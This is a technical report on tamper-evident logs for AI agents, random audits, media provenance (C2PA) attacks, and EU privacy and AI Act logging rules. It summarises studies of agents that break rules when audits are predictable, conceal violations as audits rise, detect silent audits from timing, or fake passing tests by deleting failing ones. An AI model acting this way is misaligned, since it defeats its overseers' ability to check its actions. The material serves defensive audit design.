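Suppose an account starts the day with $10,000, and the agent's log contains payments of $1,200 and $300. The account should end the day with $8,500. If the bank reports $8,100, the logged payments don't account for the missing $400.

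An auditor can do the same with files by hashing them before and after a run and checking that the logged changes account for every difference. The effects field in the Flight Recorder's records would suit this check. Comparing the customer's backup files with a list from the day before would also expose the deletion.

The auditor needs a reliable starting point and must account for other people's changes, since an employee could have paid out the missing $400. The check also can't detect actions that leave the state unchanged. If the agent paid out $400 and got it back before the bank calculated the closing balance, the totals would agree. Copying a customer's data also leaves the original files unchanged, although it may be the action that matters most to the customer.

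### What random challenges can find

An auditor who can't check every record can pick some at random and demand the data behind them. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the auditor recognises every false record they pick. A single check fails to find one with probability $1-p$, and $k$ independent checks all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

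$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks when 0.1% of records are misreported:

$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 0.96$$

The formula doesn't contain the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. But the chance of finding a false record falls to 27% if 0.01% of records are false, and to about 0.3% if only one in a million is. Random challenges can show that an operator regularly misreports, but they are of little use to a customer complaining about a single action.

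Challenges also can't detect missing records, because the auditor can only pick records that exist. An operator with a million accurate records and 10,000 unrecorded actions would pass every challenge. In the data-centre design, the auditor picks from hashes that the tap computed, so the operator can't keep traffic off the list without bypassing the tap.

Auditors can look for omissions elsewhere by sampling from a list that someone else keeps. They might pick 3,200 transactions from a bank's records and look for each one in the agent's log. If 0.1% of the bank's transactions are missing from the log, the formula again gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. This check covers only the accounts on the bank's list.

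When auditors check an agent's actions as they happen, the agent must not know which ones they have picked. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulated 500 runs in which auditors checked a random fifth and an artificial agent was told in advance which runs they would check. The agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of all runs, but the rate estimated from the audits was zero.

They also tested a real model, GPT-4.1 mini, in 4,000 runs. A planted instruction told the model to break a rule unless it saw an audit notice. The model attempted violations in 20.5% of runs, but the 776 audited runs gave an upper limit of 19.0%, which was too low. The team chose the calculation for this limit after the experiment. When the audits were silent, the upper limit stayed above the actual rate. Even a silent audit can be detected if the extra work slows down the agent's tools, because the agent may be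 able to read the delay from timestamps.

An auditor can avoid this problem by waiting until a witness holds the log's head before choosing which records to check. By then, the agent has finished acting and the operator can't change the records. But Zhu and colleagues leave out violations that the agent hides from the auditor, including actions that were never recorded.

### More audits and better concealment

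Joshua Gans and Richard Holden's 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, presents an economic model of agents that can hide their actions. Market Business News explains the model in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*. A provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can stay within its authority, or it can break the rules and work to hide what it did. In the model, more frequent audits deter some violations, but agents that still break the rules conceal their actions more thoroughly.

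A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose an agent loses 100 points if an audit finds evidence of a violation. The evidence normally has an 80% chance of surviving, but the agent can give up 4 points to reduce that chance to 20%.

| | Audits of 5% of actions | Audits of 10% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 4$ | $0.10 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 8$ |
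| Expected cost of a concealed violation | $0.05 \times 0.2 \times 100 + 4 = 5$ | $0.10 \times 0.2 \times 100 + 4 = 6$ |
| Cheaper choice | Open | Concealed |
| Chance that an audit detects it | 4% | 2% |

An agent that gains 5 points from a violation will break the rules at the lower audit rate but not at the higher one. An agent that gains 12 will break them at either rate, but when the audits double, it starts to conceal its actions and its chance of being caught falls by half. An auditor who detected fewer violations couldn't tell how much of the drop came from better behaviour and how much from concealment.

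In Gans and Holden's model, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not be able to predict before it acts which actions will be audited, and the provider must be able to set strong enough penalties. If the agent can easily erase all the evidence, larger penalties alone can't guarantee detection. An agent that can use an unrecorded path can achieve the same result without erasing anything.

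The model also covers tasks that can't be completed. If the agent gets credit only for finishing, and can lose no more than that credit, it may gain more by breaking the rules than by stopping. Giving credit for recognising that a task can't be done safely reduces this incentive.

These results are theoretical. Market Business News stresses that the paper reports no failure rates from experiments and doesn't prove that deployed agents behave this way. Real agents may not weigh benefits and drawbacks as the model assumes. But the model gives operators a reason to put records out of the agent's reach before they increase the number of audits.

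### Completeness within a boundary

An operator can defend a claim of completeness if it specifies which actions the claim covers and someone else can check them.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What the claim leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has removed records since the evening of the run | A head and record count held by a witness | Actions that the harness never recorded |
| The log contains every model request made with this account | The model provider's own copies | Actions that needed no new model request, such as the background job's |
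| The log contains every request that this database accepted from the operator | The database service's log or numbered requests | Other services and other accounts |
| The log contains every payment from this bank account | The bank's list of transactions | Payments from other accounts |
| The log contains everything that left these machines | An attested gateway and proof that there is no other way out | Changes inside the machines |

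Even these claims depend on the outside party being honest and keeping complete records. The last claim is the broadest and the hardest to support, because someone has to show that no other route exists. Claims about a single service or account are much easier to check and will often be enough, since a customer usually knows which database or bank account a dispute concerns.

Nobody can defend the claim that a log contains everything an agent did, because that would require a list of every way the agent could have acted. A contract could instead list the machines, accounts and services that the log covers. The customer in the example would then have known before the run that the second server wasn't covered, and could have asked the operator to put a recorder there or keep the agent off it.

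## How the integrity of a log differs from that of a photograph or recording

People protect photographs and recordings with the same hashes, signatures and timestamps they use for logs, but mainly to establish whether a picture, sound or video came from a particular device and what anyone has done to it since. Completeness, which causes so much trouble with logs, hardly matters for a single photograph, because nobody expects one to show everything that happened in a day.

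Checking whether footage is authentic can defend real footage as well as expose fakes. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that he and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human-rights organisation, started building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing genuine footage from places such as Syria as false.

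### Manifests, watermarks and fingerprints

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a review for Microsoft, compare three methods. One is the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. It attaches a signed history, called a *manifest*, to a media file. Apps usually present manifests to the public as "Content Credentials". In outline, a camera and a reader use one like this:

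1. The camera collects statements $A$ about the picture, such as the camera model and the time, and computes the hash $H(x)$ of the picture's data $x$.
2. It signs both together, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}(A \Vert H(x))$, and often has a timestamp authority date the signature.
3. It stores the statements, the hash and the signature in the picture's file.
4. The reader's software checks the signature, looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash.

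If the checks succeed, the picture and the statements are as the signer left them. Young and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the content true, so the reader still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

An *imperceptible watermark* is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. One program makes tiny changes to the pixels, and another can find the pattern later, often even after someone has compressed the file. The pattern may carry only a reference number that leads to a manifest stored elsewhere. Detection sometimes fails, and skilled attackers can remove or forge the pattern. By May 2026, Google had put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos, mainly to label AI-generated media, according to FutureFive's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026).

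A *perceptual fingerprint*, or soft hash, stays the same or nearly the same when a picture changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, which gives 64 bits. Compressing the picture might flip two of these bits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about 32. But a forger could replace one digit on a number plate without changing the brightness of any square enough to flip a bit.

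Young and colleagues identified 60 combinations of results that the three checks could give for a file whose maker signed it in a well-protected data centre. Only 20 justify high confidence that the file is the one the maker signed. In all 20, an exact hash matches, either because the manifest in the file is valid or because a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file, so a fingerprint match alone is never enough. These counts don't measure how often the checks succeed, because some combinations are much more common than others and most files today have no manifest.

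### Cropping a picture and changing a record

A newspaper that publishes a signed photograph will usually crop it to fit the page and compress it for the website. These changes deceive nobody, but the file no longer matches the signed hash. *RealSeal* (Radharapu and Krishna, 2024) lists this as a limitation of its own proposal for signing cameras. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) defends the strictness, because a single edit could replace the whole picture with a generated one.

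When someone crops a picture, the C2PA standard has the editing program describe the crop in a new manifest and sign the new version. The reader then has to judge whether the edits matter, preferably by comparing the new version with the original.

A log record doesn't need an integrity check that tolerates edits, because nobody has a good reason to alter it the way they might brighten a photograph or shorten a recording. Once a canonical form has removed differences in spacing and field order, any further change is a fault, so an exact hash is the right test. A tolerant fingerprint would be dangerous because it could match "exit code 1" with "exit code 0", which differ by only one character.

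Tolerating edits also helps people who want to discredit a real photograph. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine picture. The new manifest correctly records that AI modified the picture, and an app that shows only this label makes a real event look invented. They recommend showing which part of the picture was edited.

Someone could discredit a log in much the same way, by changing one unimportant record so that the whole chain fails its check. A similar remedy is available if a witness holds the head of a Merkle tree over the original log, because inclusion proofs can still confirm each unchanged record.

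### Lost metadata and missing records

Photographs often lose their manifests for innocent reasons. Some social media sites remove them when users upload a picture, and a screenshot doesn't copy the original's manifest. Google Messages now displays Content Credentials on Android phones, but *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) points out that files without them offer no such information. A reader can't conclude from a missing manifest that a photograph is fake.

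A missing manifest may look more suspicious as manifests become common. Young and colleagues report that, from January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to keep this data where technically feasible. They worry that people may then distrust genuine pictures without a manifest, such as a bystander's footage of an atrocity filmed on an ordinary phone.

A log normally stays with its keeper and has numbered records, so a gap in the numbering is evidence that something happened to the missing records, even if the cause was only a failing disk.

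A forger can also strip a photograph's manifest and sign the photograph again, and the new file need not refer to the old one. An operator who did this with an anchored log would have to explain to the witness why the new log doesn't continue from the old head.

### Order and identity

If the harness signed each of its five records separately, like five photographs, someone could remove record 2 or move it after record 3, and all the remaining signatures would still be valid. The order matters in a dispute because it shows whether the model already had the failed test results when it requested the database change. A hash chain also secures the order of the records.

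A photograph of a dented car is evidence of the dent whether or not the photographer took another picture before it. Sound and video recordings are more like logs, because removing one part can change the meaning of the rest. Cutting ten seconds from a telephone call, for example, can turn a conditional promise into an unconditional one. Kherraz notes that a chip signing live audio would have to keep up with the microphone's sample rate.

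Photographers may need to stay anonymous. If each camera has its own key, someone could collect all the pictures signed with that key and use them to identify the journalist who took them. Kherraz suggests giving each camera a set of keys and having it pick one at random. For a recorder of an agent's actions, a stable, publicly known key is an advantage, because a reader needs to know which recorder wrote the log and who ran it.

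### A picture of a screen

A camera can correctly sign a misleading picture. Radharapu and Krishna describe an attacker who uses a signing camera to photograph a high-quality print of a fake. This attack, called *recapture*, also works with a fake shown on a screen. The camera did take the picture at the stated time, and nobody has altered the file since.

The counterpart in the five-event example is the proxy that stores "exit code 0" because the harness sent it that value. The proxy's record has a valid signature and accurately copies a false tool output.

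In both cases, a second measurement closer to the source can help. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* uses a depth check to verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. It covers still images but not video. Radharapu and Krishna propose adding sound, motion and heat sensors and having a model turn the readings into a "realism score", which the camera would sign along with the picture. A screen showing a politician might have a uniform temperature, while a living person's varies across the body. They present this as an ambitious idea and report no tests of it. For the exit code, the operating-system recorder provides the second measurement.

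More sensors don't solve the problem of staged scenes. Radharapu and Krishna acknowledge that a body double or someone in a mask could still get a high score. An agent can also stage a result by deleting a failing test before running the others. The test process then really exits with code 0, and every recorder logs the same result. A reader could detect this only from a record of the deleted test or by comparing the files before and after the run.

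### Nikon's invalidated certificates

Nikon (2025) launched its Authenticity Service on 27 August 2025 with an update for the Z6III camera. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had found that, because of a flaw in a mode that combines several exposures, the camera would sign as its own photograph a picture containing material it hadn't captured. Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Horshack later got his camera to sign a completely AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

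Nikon then told users in an email, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued for the service and that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of where they came from. Honest photographers lost their proof too. A trusted timestamp couldn't have preserved it, because the flaw had existed since the service began and no date separated reliable signatures from unreliable ones.

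Some forgeries still passed after the certificates were cancelled. Cameras that didn't connect to Nikon's cloud service could go on signing. The available checking tools could look up whether a certificate was still valid, but didn't by default. When Horshack turned this check on, his forged pictures failed, but heise online's *Photo news* reported that other checking sites continued to accept them.

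Agent logs depend in the same way on the software that checks them. An operator may revoke a stolen key promptly, but a customer whose software doesn't check for revocation will still accept records that the thief signs.

### Valid signatures from a compromised phone

Google's phones that sign photos seemed better protected. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) reported that the Pixel Camera app had achieved Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme at the time. Young and colleagues also considered secure signing "relatively tractable" on phones, because a phone's hardware can report whether someone has tampered with its software.

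*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that this report can be wrong. The hardware can detect that a phone started with altered system software, but it can't reliably detect when someone takes control of the phone through a security flaw. The signing key stays locked in a security chip throughout, but the attacker can have the chip sign any picture as if it came from the camera app.

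Buchanan published an AI-generated picture that a C2PA checking site accepted as an unedited photograph, and a video that YouTube labelled as captured with a camera. The label later disappeared, and he presumes that Google removed it by hand. He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken and can't realistically be patched, because some hardware weaknesses can't be fixed in phones already sold. That is his own assessment, but his signed examples are strong evidence that a high security rating doesn't guarantee a genuine photograph.

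A recorder with a hardware key has the same weakness. Even if nobody can copy the key, whoever controls the program that sends records to be signed can get valid signatures on false ones. Remote attestation of a logging gateway needs to cover what happens after the program starts, or an intruder could take over the running program and keep using the gateway's genuine key.

### Bytes that the signature leaves out

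In October, Buchanan published an attack that exploits a different weakness, which a list of C2PA flaws had already included in June 2025. A C2PA manifest can list parts of a file that the hash skips. A PNG picture, for example, contains checksums that have to change when the camera inserts the signature, so the signature can't easily cover them. But a dishonest signer can also exclude the picture itself.

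*How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) shows that a photograph can be edited after it is signed and timestamped and still pass verification. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket before the draw and obtained a valid signature and a trusted timestamp, but excluded the entire file from the hash. After the draw, he edited the winning numbers into the picture. The hash in the manifest still matched because it was the hash of empty data, which is the same for every picture. None of the checking tools he could find flagged anything unusual.

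The timestamp authority correctly dated the signature, but the signature covered none of the picture. Rejecting files that exclude everything from the signature would be easy but not enough, because excluding even a small part can let someone change how a picture looks. Buchanan therefore proposes that the standard specify exactly which parts of each file format a signer may exclude, and that checking software enforce this.

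Log formats need a similar rule. If a writer can choose which fields its hash covers, it could leave the exit code out of the hash and still produce a valid chain. The checker should have its own list of required fields and reject any record whose hash doesn't cover them all.

### Signing inside the sensor

Most signing cameras send the picture from the sensor to a main processor, which signs it. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* explains that an attacker could intercept the data on the way and substitute a synthetic picture. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, avoid sending unsigned data to the processor by building the sensor, the hashing unit and the signing unit into a single chip. The chip continuously hashes pieces of the recording and signs the hashes, which the system uploads to a public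 repository such as a blockchain.

Their prototype measures voltages from heart muscle cells rather than taking pictures, and camera makers would have to redesign their sensors to use the method. IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* (2026), a statement from one of the institutes involved, claims that authenticity would then no longer depend on trusting software, platforms or users.

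This claim is overstated. Such a chip should stop the forgeries Buchanan made, because a compromised phone could no longer pass an arbitrary picture to the signing unit. But the chip would still sign a photograph of a screen. Kherraz also points out that cameras process almost every image after it leaves the sensor. The finished photograph therefore wouldn't match the chip's hash, and the reader would need either the original sensor data or trustworthy software to link the photograph to the hash.

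Gregory reports that Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro, signs pixel data at the time of capture. Buchanan, writing before the announcement, expected Apple's control over both hardware and software to be a significant advantage, and thought attackers might turn to photographing screens. If he is right, depth checks like Sony's will become more important as signing improves.

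### Screenshots, calls and videos in an agent's log

Some agents operate programs through a screen, and their logs may include screenshots. Suppose the agent in the example opens the database's web page after the change and takes a screenshot showing the new value. The operator later offers the screenshot as evidence that the change was correct.

A screenshot is always a picture of a screen, so a depth check is useless. Software on the operator's machine produces the picture, so there is no camera sensor to sign the light it receives. Young and colleagues consider such machines especially hard to secure. The administrator of a PC can replace or modify any program, including the one that assembles a manifest. Hardware can prevent someone from copying the signing key, but does little to stop an unauthorised program from using it. A signed screenshot from the operator's machine therefore gives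 little protection against a dishonest operator, unless a witness already holds its hash.

A recorder can store a picture more easily than a newspaper can, because it can keep the original file unchanged. But many harnesses shrink a screenshot before sending it to the model, which may make small text illegible. The record should therefore contain the hashes $H(s)$ of the original and $H(s')$ of the smaller copy, and the conversion settings. A reader can then repeat the conversion and see the image the model received. This may matter in a dispute over whether the agent ignored a warning or never received a legible one.

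For a long recording, the recorder can divide the file into segments and chain them like log records:

$$v_i = H(v_{i-1} \mathbin{\Vert} i \mathbin{\Vert} s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th segment, and $v_0$ is a starting value that identifies the recording. An hour of video in ten-second segments gives 360 hashes, or 11,520 bytes at 32 bytes each. The recorder puts the last hash and the number of segments into the agent's log. If someone then cuts a passage or shortens the recording, it no longer matches the log.

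The harness should store signed files from outside exactly as they arrived. For example, if an insurer's agent approves a payment because a customer sent it a signed photograph of a dented car, shrinking the stored photograph would break the camera's signature.

| Item | What to hash | Whose signature helps | Which time to record | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The original file and the copy sent to the model | The recorder's, preferably run by someone other than the operator | Time of capture, and an outside timestamp on the log's head | Whether the page showed the service's real data |
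| Audio of a call | Each segment, with the caller and the agent on separate tracks | The recorder's or the telephone company's | Start of the call and position of each segment | Who was speaking, and whether the voice was synthetic |
| Screen video | Each segment and the total number of segments | The recorder's, as for a screenshot | Start and end of the recording, and any pauses | What happened off screen |
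| Photograph from a customer | The complete file, including its manifest | The camera's for the picture and the harness's for its receipt | Time of capture and time of arrival | Whether the scene was real |

If the harness reused yesterday's screenshot of the same page, today's outside timestamp would still be valid. The operator could also have changed the text on the page in its browser before taking the screenshot. In both cases, the database service's record of the row would be better evidence than the screenshot.

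The log should also include the result of the signature check on the customer's photograph, the date of the check and the version of the trusted-signer list. A Nikon picture might have passed on 1 September 2025 and failed a month later, once Nikon had invalidated its certificates. With the original file and the result of the first check, an auditor can see that the picture's signature was valid when the insurer's agent handled it and that the picture now needs other evidence to support it.

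## Who may read, delete or demand the log

If an insurer stores a customer's photograph and a record of every step its agent took in handling it, the insurer has good evidence for a later dispute. It also has a growing file of personal data, which the customer may ask it to delete.

Auditors and injured customers want a log that lasts for years and that outsiders can check. Privacy officers want the company to keep as little as possible, as briefly as possible, and engineers worry about the passwords and trade secrets that end up in tool outputs. Surapani and colleagues put the human user, or the person whose data the agent handles, at the top of their hierarchy of authority, and want that person to be able to contest the agent's actions afterwards. The same person can want records both kept and deleted, since contesting a payment requires records they might otherwise want deleted.

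A witness can hold hashes of the log entries without holding their contents, but this protects the contents only if nobody can guess them.

### Guessing what a hash stands for

A reader can recover a short value from its hash in a log by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. The same method could identify one-token packets in the data-centre design. If a record contains the hash of a human approval, which can only be "yes" or "no", a reader computes $H(\text{yes})$ and $H(\text{no})$ and sees which one matches. A ten-digit telephone number has ten billion possible values, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes per second would try them all in ten seconds.

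The remedy is a *salt*, a random value $s$ that the recorder adds to the content $m$ before hashing:

$$c = H(s \mathbin{\Vert} m)$$

With a salt of 128 bits, a reader who wants to test "yes" has to try up to $2^{128}$ salts, which would take about $10^{22}$ years at the same speed. In a dispute, the operator reveals $s$ and $m$, and the reader recomputes $c$. The operator can't claim that the answer was "no", because it would have to find another salt that gives the same hash with "no".

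The salt has to stay with the protected contents. Websites usually store password salts next to the hashes, but doing that in a log would again let a reader test both answers instantly. Each value also needs a new salt, or every "yes" in the log would have the same hash and revealing one would reveal them all.

### Keeping the contents apart from the records

The Agent Flight Recorder stores the contents of each event (its *payload*) outside the short records that it chains. If the operator deletes a payload, every later hash still verifies, and a reader can still tell that the event took place but not what it contained.

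The details that stay readable in a record, such as the tool's name and the time, can reveal private information even if nobody can read the payload. For example, a record might show that someone's agent called a cancer clinic's booking tool at 2 a.m. An operator could replace the tool's name with a general category, but an auditor would then find it harder to pick out the relevant events.

The published design also hashes the payload without a salt. Most payloads have enough fields to be hard to guess, but a reader who already knows who approved an action, when, and on what prompt may have only the verdict left to guess, and could check each guess against the hash. A random salt inside each payload would prevent this and add 16 bytes per event.

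### Three keys out of a thousand

Bindschaedler and colleagues want an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand to be able to read those three and no others. They encrypt every payload with its own key, and they derive the keys in two steps with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. Nobody can work out the secret from the key. A master secret first gives a key for each epoch $t$, and the epoch key then gives a key for each event $i$ in that epoch:

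$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master}, \text{epoch\_id}_t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t, \text{event\_id}_i)$$

Suppose epoch 7 contains 1,000 events, and a customer complains about a database change. The auditor needs event 412, in which the tests failed, event 413, in which the agent changed the row, and event 590, in which it tried to undo the change. The audit goes like this:

1. The operator hands over $k_{7,412}$, $k_{7,413}$ and $k_{7,590}$, along with the three encrypted payloads, their records and their inclusion proofs. The keys take up 96 bytes. Each proof needs ten hashes, because a tree with ten levels has room for 1,024 records.
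2. The auditor decrypts each payload, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash in the record. If the operator had supplied a different text, the hashes wouldn't match.
3. The auditor computes the path from each record to the root of the tree and compares the epoch's final hash with the anchored one.

The auditor can't read event 414, because computing $k_{7,414}$ requires $K_7$. But the operator may have had reasons to offer these three events and not others, so the auditor should first get all 1,000 short records, which show the tools and times, and use them to choose which events to read.

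If a court orders the operator to surrender $K_7$, the auditor can compute all 1,000 keys and read the other 997 payloads. The other epochs stay closed unless the operator must also surrender the master secret, which opens them all. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this limit and describe their scheme as one for audits in which the operator cooperates. For the longer term, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event complied with a policy without revealing its contents.

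The operator could limit the damage in simpler ways. With the 100-event epochs used in their tests, one surrendered key would open only 100 events. The operator could also stop deriving keys and give every event an independent random key. A million such keys would take up 32 megabytes, and no single key would open more than one event. A court could still demand the keys, but it would need all of them to open the whole log.

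### Erasing a payload by destroying its key

*Cryptographic erasure* means destroying the key to encrypted data, which makes every copy unreadable, including copies on backup tapes that are hard to edit.

In the Flight Recorder's scheme, deleting $k_{7,413}$ does not erase the event, because anyone with $K_7$ can recompute the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch's key material. To erase one customer's event, the operator would decrypt the other 999 payloads, encrypt them under new keys, and destroy $K_7$. The chain would remain valid because the records hold hashes of the unencrypted payloads.

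Anyone with the master secret can compute $K_7$ again, so the operator would have to replace the master secret too, along with the keys to every other epoch. Independent random keys avoid this, because destroying one affects only one event.

Other copies may survive. The auditor who received $k_{7,413}$ may have kept it and the payload. The proxy and the database service have recorded parts of the same event, and the model provider may have its own copy of the model traffic. Several independent recorders make a log more convincing, but each has to erase its own copy.

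An operator could also use a privacy request to justify destroying an embarrassing payload. A rule could make this harder by requiring the operator to add a record of which event's payload it erased, when, and on what legal ground, without naming the person who made the request. The record wouldn't show whether the request was genuine, but an operator that erased forty payloads in the week after an accident would have to explain why.

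### The European right to erasure

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when a company no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn consent. The regulation doesn't define erasure, so lawyers disagree about whether making data unreadable is enough.

Supporters of key destruction can cite a 2018 decision by the Austrian data protection authority, which accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure and didn't require that recovery be impossible forever. The French authority, CNIL, was more cautious in its blockchain guidance that year. It wrote that making encrypted data practically inaccessible moves a company closer to the effects of erasure, but did not call it erasure. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised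 in draft guidelines from 2025 against putting personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles.

Sceptics also argue that if someone breaks the cipher in thirty years, every stored copy of an "erased" payload will become readable. An operator can largely avoid this by deleting the encrypted payload as well as the key, since the payload sits in ordinary storage and the chain doesn't depend on it. Key destruction then matters only for copies the operator can't reach.

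After the payload, the key and the salt are all deleted, the short record remains. The hash is then practically a random number, so the operator has a good case that it has erased the contents. That case is much weaker if the readable part of the record still contains a customer number. Bindschaedler and colleagues present cryptographic erasure as an operational method and don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR. They think this depends on the jurisdiction, on how easily someone could link the remaining details to a person, and on how long the operator keeps them.

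Article 17 also has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A customer suing over an agent's payment therefore can't usually force the operator to erase the evidence during the case. It is harder to say how long an operator may keep every customer's records in case one of them sues.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." over their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* uses it under its own authority, so most operators, as this report uses the term, are deployers.

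For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the article also requires the logs to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. These logs must therefore contain some of the data that people would most like erased.

Many agents fall outside the article. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk uses. An agent that repairs a program and updates a database, or one that handles insurance claims for dented cars, probably isn't high-risk.

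Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law, "in particular" the law on personal data, can set a different period, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The Act therefore doesn't automatically override a request for erasure. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, as BAUER GROUP's compliance guide *Record-Keeping* notes. Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request for access to logs that a provider controls. That article gives customers no such right, although the GDPR lets people ask for the personal data a company holds about them.

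None of these duties applies yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Legal 500 points out that the new dates will not move if the standards are late again. A system already in use before the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

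According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the European Commission can limit Articles 9–15 and 17–25 for certain Annex I products where other EU law protects people at least as well. This power covers the logging duties in Articles 12 and 19, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures, timestamps or witnesses, and Bindschaedler and colleagues read it as requiring no cryptographic tamper evidence. A plain log file that an administrator can edit could therefore meet its wording. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but an operator that edits its own log isn't an unauthorised third party. An operator that falsified its log might still break other laws.

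### Standards for AI logs, and NIST's work on agents

Technical standards could fill in what the law leaves open. Companies don't have to follow them, but a provider that follows a *harmonised* standard, one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The first standard cited for the AI Act covers quality management, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

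| Standard | Stage | Planned publication in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, on logging by AI systems | Vote on the draft from November 2025 to February 2026; final draft by June 2026 | 14 June 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, on logging under the AI Act | Sent out for comments on 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |

Smith explains in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international and European standards belong together. The international standard supplies the technical basis, and the European one links it to the AI Act. Both planned dates fall only about six months before December 2027.

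*Artificial intelligence*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), is the version of ISO/IEC 24970 that went to the vote. It has separate clauses on access for third parties, users and providers. It requires organisations to identify what protection their logs need for integrity and confidentiality, but leaves that choice to them. It lists checking the log for tampering among the steps that logging "can include".

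The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is stricter about how long logs must last. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to make sure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. That could take far longer than six months, for example if a hiring system rejected qualified applicants for years before anyone noticed. The draft also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is more than a hash chain can establish.

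The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, and it took comments until 2 April. Among other topics, the paper covers auditing, including how agents could log their actions verifiably and how to trace an action back to a human's authorisation. It proposes a possible project and asks for advice, so it creates no duty to seal a log.

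### Who can check what, and who pays

Without a legal duty to protect logs cryptographically, what each party can check depends mostly on what the operator has agreed to hand over.

| Party | What it can check on its own | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The contents and hashes of its own log | Outside records, to find what its harness never logged |
| Customer | Little, unless it holds a head or can get one from a witness | The payload, its key and an inclusion proof |
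| Regulator | The same as the customer | Access to the log, which it can demand for high-risk systems |
| Service or other company that dealt with the agent | Its own record of the request | The operator's records of who approved the request and why |

Anchoring the log doesn't make the payloads available, so Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the parties need a separate agreement on storage and disclosure.

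The operator usually stores most of the data. At the Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, an operator with a million events a day would collect about 94 gigabytes in six months, which fits on a laptop. Screenshots and complete model requests would take up far more. Witnesses store only heads, which take up very little space.

The AI Act requires providers to keep logs only when those logs are under their control. If a company runs an agent it bought on its own machines, the vendor may have no logs to keep, and the duty falls on the company as deployer. If the vendor hosts the agent, the company may have no logs of its own and will depend on the vendor's in a dispute.

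A contract can reduce this dependence. The customer could store encrypted copies of the payloads while an independent escrow agent holds the keys. The payloads would then survive the vendor's bankruptcy, and the escrow agent could still erase an event by destroying that event's key, even if the customer keeps the encrypted copy.
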